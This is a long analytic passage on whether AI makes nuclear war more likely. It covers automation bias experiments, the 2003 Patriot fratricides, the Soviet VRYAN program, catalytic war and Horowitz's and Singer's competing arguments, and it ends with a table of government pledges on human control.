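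### Automation bias in the laboratory

Bayes' rule describes how an officer ought to weigh an alarm against other evidence, but experiments on automation bias suggest that people often don't look at that evidence. In the best-known experiment, published in 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick put 80 students in a simple flight simulator. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, gives the details.

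The students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that alerted them when an event needed a response. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always correct. The aid missed six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), compared with 0.18 (3 per cent) for students without it. Psychologists call these omission errors. Students with the aid also made commission errors by following wrong instructions that the other instruments contradicted. They followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65 per cent), and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

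Professional pilots have made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a display falsely reported an engine fire. The pilots had heard beforehand about five other indicators of a fire, yet virtually all shut down the engine. Afterwards they said the message alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots in such tests were also likely to "remember" confirming signs that were never there.

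Students with the aid still gave more correct responses overall than those without it, 88.67 out of 100 against 83.68. They also underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 82 per cent when it was 94. So warning officers that a system makes mistakes may not be enough to make them check it.

Skitka also tested remedies on 144 students. Adding a second crew member made no difference, nor did displaying the word "verify" or telling students that they must check every instruction. Teaching them about automation bias lowered the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it did not reduce omission errors. Mosier and colleagues found that professional pilots who felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But the researchers' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect, so the pilots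 who felt accountable may have been more careful to begin with.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado, and both men aboard died. Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and recommended firing. The Patriot crew thought they were defending their own post, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

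Army investigators quoted by Horowitz and colleagues found a culture of "trusting the system without question" among Patriot crews. But automation bias was only one cause. The Cove, an Australian Army website, attributes the loss of the Tornado to several compounding failures. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) adds that the Army had cut crews' training and experience after the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the Army's later effort to keep Patriot crews more alert, had warned of such accidents in 1992.

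After the Tornado was lost, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone could check again before the system fired. Radar interference then caused Patriot to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge ordered crews to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, found a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it.

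Nuclear watch officers work under some of the same conditions that contributed to these errors. They monitor systems that rarely raise an alarm, and they have little time to respond when an alarm comes. After the Patriot shootings, an American general described the Patriot crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Skitka's students did no better with a second crew member, and adding people could also fail to prevent errors in nuclear command. Several officers offer less protection than their number suggests if they are all looking at the same machine's assessment.

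The stakes in these cases were very different from those of a nuclear alarm. A student lost almost nothing by pressing the wrong button, an airliner can land with one engine shut down, and the crew that shot down the Tornado believed that waiting could kill them. In each case, obeying the machine seemed to carry little risk or to be the safer choice. A nuclear watch officer only reports an alarm, but the leaders who receive the report know that acting on a false one would be catastrophic, which gives everyone a stronger reason to check. Petrov did check, and overruled his computer, but he is a single case. The experiments show that the bias exists among capable people who know the machine can fail, but not how often it would affect nuclear officers.

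### Normal accidents

Normal accident theory explains the loss of the F-18 better than automation bias does, because the commanders had distrusted the machine enough to add a safeguard, and the safeguard became part of the accident. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious failures are bound to happen sooner or later in systems that are both complex, so that parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that one event triggers the next with little time or opportunity for anyone to step in.

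Horowitz and colleagues argue that automation can tighten the coupling between parts of a system and speed up the sequence of events. Testing cannot find every fault. In 2007 eight American F-22 fighters lost their navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications when they crossed the international date line. NASA once eliminated the errors in its space shuttle software, but that software had only about 500,000 lines of code, while the F-35 fighter's has more than 20 million. In a nuclear system, a false track might prompt an alert that the opponent's AI classifies as preparation for an attack. The opponent's counter-alert would then seem to confirm the original error.

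Unlike airlines, military organisations also cannot put safety above everything else. The political scientist Scott Sagan described an "always-never" dilemma, in which nuclear forces must always be able to launch on a valid order and never launch without one. He thought guaranteeing both was effectively impossible. Any safeguard against unauthorised launch may also slow an authorised one.

Designers can loosen the coupling, however. Soviet planners built in a delay by waiting for nuclear explosions before retaliating, and a state could let AI analyse warning data without connecting its output to any alert order. Organisations can also learn from accidents. Hawley credits the Army with adding oversight of Patriot's firing decisions and teaching crews to question its classifications, although he still considers their training too short.

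Perrow's theory is hard to test against the nuclear record. Decades without an accidental nuclear war are consistent with both good management and a system whose rare accident has not yet happened. The theory gives a good reason to keep AI out of any step that changes the status of forces. But a government cannot use it to estimate how likely a disaster is, or to judge whether AI would cause more accidents than the older computers it replaced.

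### VRYAN and biased inputs

VRYAN, a Soviet computer program, shows how a decision aid can go wrong without malfunctioning. The KGB, the Soviet security service, developed it in the 1970s to compare Soviet and American power. Its name was a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The main account is the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret American review that the government later released in part.

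VRYAN reportedly combined about 40,000 weighted items on military, economic and political strength, and around 200 KGB employees updated it. It measured Soviet power relative to American power, which was fixed at 100. The experts behind it considered the Soviet Union safe from an American first strike at 60 and in serious danger below 40. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. The Politburo, the top Soviet leadership body, reportedly received results monthly.

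The data were one source of bias. Horowitz and colleagues write that intelligence officers tended to send information that fitted their leaders' belief that Washington was seeking the ability to strike first. The results then reinforced that belief. From 1981 the KGB also ran a worldwide search for signs of an attack under nearly the same name. It required its officers in the United States to track, among other things, the movement of gold, fine jewellery and rare paintings.

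The program was also biased by its central assumption that the United States might attack once it was far enough ahead. The Soviet Union may well have been falling behind, as the scores suggested, but a measure of relative strength can't show whether anyone intends to attack. In terms of the earlier calculation, VRYAN could raise leaders' estimate of the chance of attack before any sensor had detected anything. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board suspected that the numbers were especially persuasive because almost all the top Soviet leaders had trained as engineers.

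VRYAN's importance is uncertain. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which had no access to the individual data items, called the program's influence on the Politburo unclear and found no sign of a link to military plans. Fischer (1997) concludes in a study of the Soviet alert that the fear of attack was probably genuine and not propaganda. Documents from the National Security Archive (2018) show that concern about war reached the Politburo and the General Staff in 1983. But the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* notes that historians still disagree about whether the events of that year justified such fears. None of this evidence establishes that the computer caused the fear rather than quantifying one that already existed.

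Human analysts without such a program also made serious mistakes. In 1984 American intelligence agencies said that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict, and the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board later judged that the evidence had never supported such certainty. A well-designed AI might have listed several possible explanations and the reports that supported each. But this would have helped only if leaders wanted to hear more than one explanation and officers were willing to report that nothing was happening.

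### Catalytic nuclear war

In a catalytic nuclear war, a third party provokes two nuclear states into fighting each other. During the Cold War, strategists feared that a small or new nuclear power might do this to the United States and the Soviet Union. *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (Johnson, 2021) argues that the idea deserves another look because the third party would no longer need a nuclear weapon. It could tamper with early-warning satellites or radars, or with the information that leaders use to interpret them. One state would see signs of an attack and respond, and its rival would react to the response.

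In the journal version, *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, he suggests that this is becoming easier for a non-state group than acquiring a bomb. In War on the Rocks, he classes it as unintentional, along with accidental and inadvertent escalation. It is unintentional only for the two states that end up fighting, since the third party intends it.

Johnson's modern example is from 2016, when a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that his country had nuclear weapons too. The Israeli defence ministry then said the report was fictitious. The episode shows that a false story can fool a senior official in a nuclear state. It is weak evidence about AI inside nuclear systems, because no warning system was involved and Pakistan's response went no further than a tweet.

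A forger would do best to wait for a crisis, when a single alarm is most convincing. Knowing that alarms can be forged offers some protection. If officers in the crisis example thought that faults and forgeries together produced a false alarm once in 1,000 readings instead of once in 10,000, the chance that an alarm was real would drop from 91 per cent to about 50 per cent. But they would also doubt a real warning.

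Johnson acknowledges that no catalytic nuclear war has ever occurred and that an attack on early-warning systems would probably be beyond less sophisticated groups. He expects AI to lower that barrier, and Williams, in her article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, cites recent evidence that both states and non-state actors have tried to use advanced AI in cyber operations. It would be much harder to deceive a nuclear power's satellites and radars simultaneously during a crisis, without either side checking with the other. For now, the most likely culprit would be a government with strong cyber forces, and it would have to believe it could escape both discovery and the effects of the war it started.

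## The case that the effect depends on trust and on secure arsenals

Pessimists worry most about people who trust a machine too much. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's policy office for emerging capabilities from 2022 to 2024, shares this worry. But in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* he argues that trust in a technology rises and falls as people gain experience with it, so AI could make nuclear war more likely at one time and less likely at another. He also argues that how much risk states take with AI will depend on whether they believe their nuclear forces would survive an attack.

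### Three stages of trust

Horowitz starts from the gap between how well a technology works and how well its users think it works. Users who overrate it stop looking for its errors, and those who underrate it ignore its help. In *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), a Texas National Security Review interview about the article, he gives the example of an algorithm that people treat as right 90 or 95 per cent of the time when it is right 80 per cent of the time.

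Horowitz expects a new technology to pass through three stages. In one of these, the automation bias period, expectations exceed performance. This does little harm if the armed forces never field the technology, but if they do, watch officers may accept an alarm that Petrov would have questioned. Leaders may also take chances in a crisis because they overestimate how much they can learn from AI surveillance about the opponent's forces. He thinks AI is most likely to damage strategic stability at this stage.

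Disappointment then leads to the trust gap period, when the technology keeps improving but users no longer trust it. Horowitz gives the example of the American Civil War, in which leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles even though breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. He also cites a survey in which soldiers who call in air strikes preferred crewed aircraft to drones, even when the two had identical capabilities. In the nuclear case, officers might reject or ignore a tool that would have exposed a false alarm.

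Both mistakes can be large. In the earlier crisis example, a second, independent system missed only 1 per cent of attacks, so its silence cut the chance of attack from 91 per cent to about 9 per cent. Officers who wrongly believed that it missed half of all attacks would still put the chance at 83 per cent, and their leaders might retaliate against an attack that never happened. If the system actually missed half of all attacks and the officers thought it missed 1 per cent, its silence would reassure them when an attack was 83 per cent likely.

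In the calibrated period, expectations roughly match performance. Horowitz thinks experience, training and generational change lead to this period, though not always smoothly. An early accident can turn an organisation against a technology for years, and some products, such as DVD players, never go through a period of hype. He adds that a little distrust of a good warning system may even be useful, because it keeps officers checking it.

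Horowitz's best evidence comes from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a study he wrote with Lauren Kahn. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little, then levelled off among those who knew most. This supports the claim that knowledge eventually helps, but not the order of the stages in his model, which puts overconfidence before distrust rather than after it. The two could be compatible, since the study describes individuals and the model describes a whole community of users, but the study compares people with different levels of knowledge and does not follow anyone through the stages.

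### Secure arsenals and dangerous gambles

Horowitz's central prediction is that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. His examples include early warning without human watch officers, automatic launch triggers and uncrewed vehicles armed with nuclear weapons.

The argument concerns speed, because AI may allow conventional forces to find and strike targets much faster than before. A state whose missiles or submarines would survive can tolerate this, because it can retaliate however quickly the attack comes. A state without that assurance may fear decapitation, the loss of its leaders before they can give an order. It then has reason to launch on warning, to give lower commanders launch authority in advance, or to automate steps that people perform too slowly. Automation might also give such a state a more reliable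 means of retaliation, such as an uncrewed submarine that could stay at sea for months instead of returning to port as often as a crewed one.

The United States fits the prediction well. It has good reason to trust its retaliatory forces, and Horowitz notes that its senior officials have sounded unenthusiastic about AI in core nuclear functions.

Russia is harder to fit into the theory. It has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, yet Poseidon, Perimeter and Russian talk of uncrewed nuclear bombers all suggest a greater willingness to automate. Horowitz points to Russia's conventional inferiority to the United States, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war, and to its long-standing fear of an American decapitation strike. Fear of decapitation fits the theory, but conventional inferiority fits less well because a state with a weak army can still have a secure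 arsenal. The Soviet evidence is also mixed, since fear of decapitation helped to produce Perimeter but, if Podvig is right, top leaders did not support the fully automatic version.

Horowitz expects North Korea and Pakistan to find automation relatively tempting because they may see their arsenals as vulnerable, but he has no evidence of what either is doing. In the Texas National Security Review interview, he tells listeners to worry about North Korea rather than the United States, though he also says he has "no idea what North Korea actually thinks".

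The theory would be much less plausible if a state that trusts its second-strike capability, such as the United States, took people out of early warning or launch. It would also be much less plausible if a state that fears for its arsenal and has the technology to automate refused to do so even as its rivals' forces became faster. China could provide a test over time. Horowitz thinks China is building up its nuclear forces partly to make them more reliable, so its interest in risky automation should fade as those forces become more secure. If that interest grew instead, the theory would be harder to defend.

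A government's confidence in its arsenal is hard to measure, because governments rarely admit that their weapons are vulnerable and may exaggerate the danger to win money for new ones. Researchers would need evidence of what leaders believed before they decided what to automate. Without it, the argument fits almost any outcome, because researchers can infer how secure a government felt from whether it automated. Horowitz himself raises the possibility that only the United States has a fully reliable second-strike capability, in which case most nuclear states would have some reason to gamble on automation. Public pledges of human control do not prove that a state feels secure, because, as he points out, it could keep such a pledge and still adopt launch on warning.

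### Which way autocrats lean

The political system may matter as well. Horowitz argues that autocrats distrust their own people and often their own armed forces. They promote officers for loyalty and fear that soldiers may disobey orders, including an order to use nuclear weapons. Replacing some of those soldiers with machines would leave fewer people who could refuse to launch. On this reasoning, autocracies might accept riskier uses of AI than democracies would, even if their arsenals are equally secure.

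But autocrats also dislike giving up power, which they would do by letting a machine decide on its own. In the interview, Horowitz draws on Dan Reiter's book *Untied Hands* (2025), which argues that leaders keep ways out of a crisis open and so have more control over escalation than many theories assume. A leader who lets software make a launch decision loses those ways out. Horowitz thinks the desire for control has so far been the stronger influence in both democracies and autocracies.

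An autocrat could satisfy both motives by keeping the decision and automating the steps that follow it. This is the more worrying possibility, because the people who carry out those steps might also stop an unauthorised or mistaken launch. The ruler would still have to trust whoever writes and maintains the software, and disloyalty might be harder to detect in a programmer than in an officer.

Nine nuclear states are too few to separate the effect of autocracy from that of an insecure arsenal. Comparing North Korea with the United States doesn't help, because North Korea is an autocracy with an insecure arsenal and the United States differs on both counts. India would be a more useful case because it is a democracy with a much smaller arsenal than the American one. If India moved towards risky automation, an insecure arsenal would look like the better explanation.

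### What AI could make safer

Horowitz thinks people too rarely ask who or what did a job before AI, and how well. Watch officers get tired and, like AI systems, have to train on simulated attacks. A system that makes mistakes may still be an improvement if the people it assists make more of them. Lin, who is more cautious, sees benefits in less dramatic work such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*.

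The benefit optimists mention most often is that software that recognises a launch sooner could give leaders more time to consider their response. Horowitz argues that this would make it easier for them to deliberate instead of acting on instinct, and make a false warning less likely to lead to a pre-emptive strike. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could instead speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis. The outcome depends on how governments use the time they save. Leaders gain nothing if planners respond to faster warning by scheduling faster decisions, or if the software also produces so many reports that reading them takes up the extra time.

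In War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), Michael Depp and Paul Scharre also thought AI could improve early warning and make retaliatory forces more resilient. They raised the idea of using two AI systems with different algorithms and training data, much as the United States already uses two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack. The two systems would be less likely to fail for the same reason.

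Depp and Scharre wanted Washington to renounce "dead hand" systems and nuclear weapons on drones that can return to base. Unlike a missile, such a drone can be sent out on patrol before anyone has decided to strike, and its operators might then lose control of the nuclear weapon it carries. The US military has lost drones before, including a small Army drone that flew more than 600 miles from southern Arizona to Denver in 2017 after its operators lost communications with it.

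Two years later, in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) were somewhat more encouraged about diplomacy. In January 2024 they had only rumours of an agreement with China on AI in nuclear command, but by 2026 they could cite China's public statement with the United States in November 2024, which they called a valuable first step. They also reported that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though work continued on uses such as cybersecurity for NC3. The Pentagon was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office functions, and had used it to support intelligence and planning for operations in Iran.

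That emphasis does not keep AI out of nuclear decisions. Horowitz says some integration is inevitable because nuclear command relies partly on the same sensors as conventional forces.

AI might also help verify arms control, a use that Onderco and Zutt suggested in 2021 and that Messmer mentions as promising. Inspectors might use it to compare satellite images of missile bases with the numbers a state has declared. Nobody in this debate has worked the idea out in much detail. The same software could also help an attacker find the launchers of states that rely on hiding them.

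### Understanding an opponent

AI might also help leaders to see a crisis from the other side. Holmes and Wheeler, whose argument appears in Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, think that unemotional analysis could help decision-makers identify an opponent's possible motives in a crisis like the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. This could be valuable when fear and aggression look alike from outside. They want AI to complement human judgement rather than replace it, because a machine cannot feel the fear or trust that influences leaders.

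Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, proposes a more ambitious tool. He wants the Pentagon to build models of Chinese leaders and their objectives and use them to estimate how China would react to particular American strikes. In his example, a conventional attack destroys a naval base on Hainan island. The model might give a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, a 20 per cent chance of no response, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat these figures as one input among others.

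The percentages are the weak part of the proposal, because nobody could check a 2 per cent estimate against experience. The event has never happened, and its circumstances would not recur. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay makes a more defensible suggestion, using AI to explore many ways a conflict might escalate without claiming to predict which one will occur. He thinks refusing such help is itself a risk, because nuclear strategists otherwise have only a few real crises and a limited number of war games to learn from.

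Johnson, in *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink*, is less comfortable with machine-made scenarios. He contrasts them with war games and scenario planning, which discipline people's imagination by making them work through uncertainty. A planner who receives a finished scenario skips that work. Holmes and Wheeler's version therefore seems safer than Peters's, because leaders may be less inclined to ask questions when they are given a table of probabilities than when they are given a list of possible motives.

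### Whether users can become calibrated

Horowitz's theory is more useful for identifying opposite errors than for predicting which one to expect in a given year, because he describes his curve as notional and gives no dates. Different parts of a military may also be at different stages at once. A young officer may trust an algorithm that her commander refuses to use, and the commander may distrust AI for warning but value it for surveillance. Johnson (2026), in *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making*, adds that flexible leaders who think in probabilities are likely to handle machine advice differently from inflexible, doctrine-bound ones. If so, a change of president could affect how that advice is used more than ten years of experience with the technology would.

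The stages also depend on users being able to find out how well a system works. Users can partly do this for missile detection. But data on opponents' intentions is scarce, so officers would get little feedback on a system that estimates them, and might use it for decades without learning how far to trust it. Horowitz's model is therefore more convincing for early warning than for the kind of tool Peters proposes.

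Training is his main remedy, and the evidence for it is encouraging but incomplete. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) finds that people at the US Military Academy at West Point are better calibrated about AI and less prone to automation bias than the general public. But the academy also selects its students, so it is hard to know how much of the difference is due to training. In Skitka's experiments, training reduced only one of the two kinds of error. Training individual operators would also do little about a bad decision by senior commanders to rely on a system.

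The pace of AI progress is also uncertain. Horowitz reasons that very fast progress could reduce accidents because systems would become reliable sooner, while slow progress would lead armed forces to wait. He considers the worst case to be in between, when there is enough enthusiasm for AI to be deployed but it still has serious faults. To show how much experts disagree about the pace, he cites a 2017 survey of AI researchers. On average, respondents expected AI to be able to do mathematical research itself in about 45 years, with answers ranging from about 15 years to almost 85.

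AI has advanced faster than even the earliest of those dates implied. In 2026 it disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős posed in 1946, and it went on to solve other long-standing mathematical problems. These results are weak evidence about missile warning, because mathematicians can check a proof but nobody can test a warning system on a real nuclear attack. But they suggest that the stages could be much shorter than the history of rifles implies. Officers might need years to learn one system's weaknesses, only for another system with different ones to replace it. Faster progress could also improve surveillance, which Horowitz acknowledges would increase the threat to some states' retaliatory forces.

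In the interview, Horowitz says he could be wrong if armed forces add many small AI tools, each good but imperfect, whose interactions create a danger that nobody can measure. He is reluctant to give much weight to a risk that its proponents cannot spell out. Yet Shanahan expects AI to enter both NC3 and the wider military networks that feed into it over the next decade, which would create the conditions for such a failure. Even a state with a completely secure arsenal could reach that point through a series of sensible purchases, without knowingly taking a large risk.

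### Confidence-building measures

Horowitz doubts that states can verify limits on AI in nuclear command, because few governments would let a rival inspect their nuclear software. He instead proposes confidence-building measures, which are less formal than arms control treaties and aim to prevent a war that neither side wants. They can include information exchanges, observer visits, rules for military operations and limits on readiness. One example is a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which sixty countries have endorsed.

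One of his proposals is an agreement to keep a human in control of every nuclear launch. It would rule out automatic triggers but allow AI to recognise patterns in warning data. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that such agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Depp and Scharre had already listed some of the details to settle, such as whether a human may just pass an algorithm's recommendation to the president or must also examine the data behind it.

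He also proposes an autonomous incidents agreement for military systems that use machine learning, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. The 1972 agreement used notification and information sharing to make naval encounters less likely to cause a misunderstanding, and Horowitz credits it with a mild reduction in the risk of accidental conflict. Under the new agreement, if a software fault sent an American drone towards a Chinese ship, Washington would have an agreed channel for explaining the fault, and Beijing might already know something about that type of drone. Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation, since a state cannot easily prove that software failed by accident. Horowitz expects the agreement to work best in peacetime.

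An incidents agreement would do less about decision support, because an AI that gives a leader bad advice causes no collision or stray aircraft for the other side to ask about. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) criticised the main existing initiatives for not adequately addressing how both decision support and autonomous weapons could lead to nuclear escalation.

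States might also share AI safety techniques, a modern counterpart to the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The aim would be to make a rival's AI safer without making it more capable, but Horowitz admits it is unclear how this could work technically. A method that makes a warning algorithm more reliable also makes it more useful, and the United States may hesitate to give China any help with AI.

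Horowitz's theory predicts that states that doubt their second-strike capability would be the hardest to persuade to sign an agreement against automatic triggers, because they have the most reason to want them. In a footnote, he adds that larger arsenals or better launch vehicles might reduce the need for dangerous uses of AI. If he is right, a treaty that kept a vulnerable state's arsenal small could push that state towards the automation that other agreements were meant to prevent.

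## The case that the danger lies in human decisions, not machine launch

Horowitz thinks a government that fears for its arsenal might automate parts of its nuclear forces. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), the defence analyst Singer argues that leaders will still always keep the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that the fear of losing it to a machine draws money and attention away from more realistic dangers. He nonetheless believes that AI makes nuclear war more likely, because AI outside nuclear command can make leaders feel less secure, mislead them or leave them less time to decide.

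### Why leaders would keep the decision

Some of Singer's reasons are technical. An AI trusted with nuclear decisions would have to withstand an opponent's attempts to manipulate its inputs, and developers have no nuclear wars to train it on. He accepts that the technology may improve and that governments can change or ignore laws, so his main argument is political. Leaders would be reluctant to delegate the decision to use nuclear weapons, because it would be the most important of their lives and people who reach the top of a government are usually confident in their own judgement. Voters would object too. Only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time".

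Authoritarian rulers have still less reason to hand the launch decision to a machine. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, may order a nuclear launch. Singer also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. That is weak evidence, because an army would be unlikely to advertise such a project.

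The political argument works well for a leader who is alive and can reach the armed forces, but the Soviet Perimeter system was meant for use after the leaders had been killed. Depp and Scharre write in War on the Rocks that Perimeter left the launch to a junior officer, so it does not refute Singer. Still, leaders who feared a decapitation strike did arrange in advance to give up the decision, and self-confidence would not stop a leader from giving it to a machine.

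### What armed forces want from AI

Singer expects armed forces to buy AI where it saves money, time or staff, or where their current performance is poor. Over 90 per cent of military jobs are in support roles such as medicine and logistics, and most military AI is used in those roles too. In combat, AI is most useful for finding a moving target, striking it, checking the result and repeating the process. During the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets, and all sides used AI to track and select targets. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, are mostly for large targets that planners chose long ago, and nobody expects to use them in repeated strikes over several months.

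This is true of cities and missile silos but less so of missiles on trucks. In the same war, American drones searched for hidden Iranian missiles and tried to destroy them. Armed forces that get better at this also get better at finding mobile nuclear launchers, so software that Singer would class as non-nuclear can still threaten a rival's nuclear arsenal.

### Arms racing

Competition in AI is a security dilemma, and Singer thinks it is worse than earlier arms races because leaders see little value in second place. Germany launched 59 per cent as many large warships as Britain between 1908 and 1912 (17 to 29), yet its navy fought the British to a draw at Jutland in 1916. China deters the United States with 16 per cent as many warheads (about 600 to 3,700). Singer doubts that any leader would accept similar ratios in AI, particularly if a rival's lead might become permanent. Governments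 also don't know whether a few very advanced models would matter more than many ordinary ones in wide use, so they don't know which kind of AI to race for.

Singer does not explain how such a race would end in nuclear war. The most direct route would be a preventive attack, one made now because the attacker expects the balance of power to worsen later. A government that expected its rival to gain a permanent lead might think each year of waiting weakened its position. It could also build more nuclear weapons as insurance, which would alarm others.

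Singer's own figures give some reason for calm. China's 600 warheads deter because some would probably survive an attack, and an American lead in AI would change this only if it helped to destroy or intercept them. Leaders may still act on exaggerated fears. In the 1950s many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead in bombers, and then in missiles. Singer says that both errors contributed to the Cuban missile crisis, presumably because the American build-up left Moscow far behind. He also quotes the second Trump administration's claim that AI "will decide the future" and a similar remark by Vladimir Putin in 2017. These remarks show how governments talk about the AI race, but he offers no case in which the race has changed a state's nuclear forces.

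### Deception and misjudgement

Armed forces that rely on AI will try to fool each other's systems, and China has practised this in recent war games. Political leaders are also targets. Singer reports that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online. Shanahan warns that an adversary could fake a recording of a leader making a statement in a crisis, or use language models to write disinformation that distorts warning indicators or internal military messages.

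Neither cites a case in which a fake changed a decision about using force. Pakistan's defence minister believed an ordinary false news story in 2016, so this kind of deception does not depend on AI, although AI makes it cheaper and more convincing. The danger is probably greatest when two nuclear states are already fighting and officials have little time to check what they see.

Singer worries more about leaders who deceive themselves. Before 1914, many Europeans thought railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker, which encouraged governments to move quickly after the assassination in Sarajevo. The technology in fact favoured the defender, and the result was four years of trench warfare. Singer sees the same belief in current claims that AI rewards whoever strikes first in a conventional war. If two nuclear-armed rivals believed this, even wrongly, each would have a reason to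 start a war that might turn nuclear.

Such errors are hard to correct in peacetime. A state can count its rival's ships and missiles, but it can learn little from the size of a rival's data centres about how well its AI would perform in battle. Governments also hide their best systems, so two military AIs may first be used against each other in a real war. Singer says miscalculation would then be "almost certain". That goes too far, because commanders who know they can't predict the outcome might also become more cautious. But misjudgement is the most convincing of his three routes, since leaders have often misjudged new weapons and could do so again without trusting a machine.

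### The speed of war

At 350 strikes a day, senior officials cannot consider each target carefully, and some targets may matter to the opponent's nuclear forces. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), the association's head, Daryl Kimball, warns that autonomous weapons might attack nuclear-related infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation. He writes that India carried out such an attack during its 2025 war with Pakistan. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, so the case shows that states take this risk but not how large it is.

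Lin's example of inadvertent escalation involved satellites that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, sees the same risk in the Pentagon's plan to integrate conventional and nuclear command systems. A faster war would leave less time to clear up such a misunderstanding.

Singer focuses on new delivery systems, especially hypersonic boost-glide weapons such as Russia's Avangard. A rocket carries the weapon up, and the weapon then glides and manoeuvres towards its target. It can avoid sensors and get closer than an intercontinental missile before the defender detects it, though it is not much faster. Singer estimates that leaders would have less than ten minutes to decide, compared with 15 to 30 minutes for older missiles.

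That estimate probably overstates the change for a state with early-warning satellites, which can detect the rocket's heat at launch. The defender mainly loses time to confirm the attack by radar and work out where the weapon is going. Soviet missile submarines near the American coast had already shortened warning times in the 1970s. It is also uncertain how much AI adds to the problem. Singer says AI-enabled controls and navigation help the weapon to manoeuvre, but he does not compare this weapon with a glide weapon that lacks them.

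Singer's point about human judgement does not depend on the exact number of minutes. People under stress tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. Many of the most dangerous American proposals in the Cuban missile crisis came in its early days, and President Kennedy's advisers had time to reject them. Singer therefore wants arms control to focus on hypersonic weapons, which inspectors could count. Limiting these weapons may be technically easier than regulating software, but not politically easier, as the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired in early 2026.

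### What governments have promised

Singer calls measures to keep AI away from nuclear weapons "purely symbolic". He thinks Joe Biden and Xi Jinping found it easy to agree on human control in November 2024 because neither would have considered anything else. But promises of human control differ in what they cover, and some go well beyond the launch decision. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects most of them.

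| Text | What must stay under human control | Does it cover the information leaders receive? |
|---|---|---|
| American, British and French paper, August 2022 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Biden–Xi understanding, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 | The execution of the president's decisions | No |
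| Indian statement, February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons | No |
| US report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Yes |

The 2022 paper is the broadest, although Shanahan notes that it never mentions AI. The Biden–Xi text is much narrower. In one sentence the two presidents affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in another they called for prudence in developing military AI. Neither sentence limits the use of AI in early warning or planning.

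In *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, the U.S. Congress declared it American policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle that people must act to carry out the president's nuclear orders. Singer lists the section among the laws and agreements "prohibiting fully autonomous nuclear decisions", but it contains no prohibition. In the same section, Congress welcomed AI as a way to strengthen early-warning networks and make planning more efficient.

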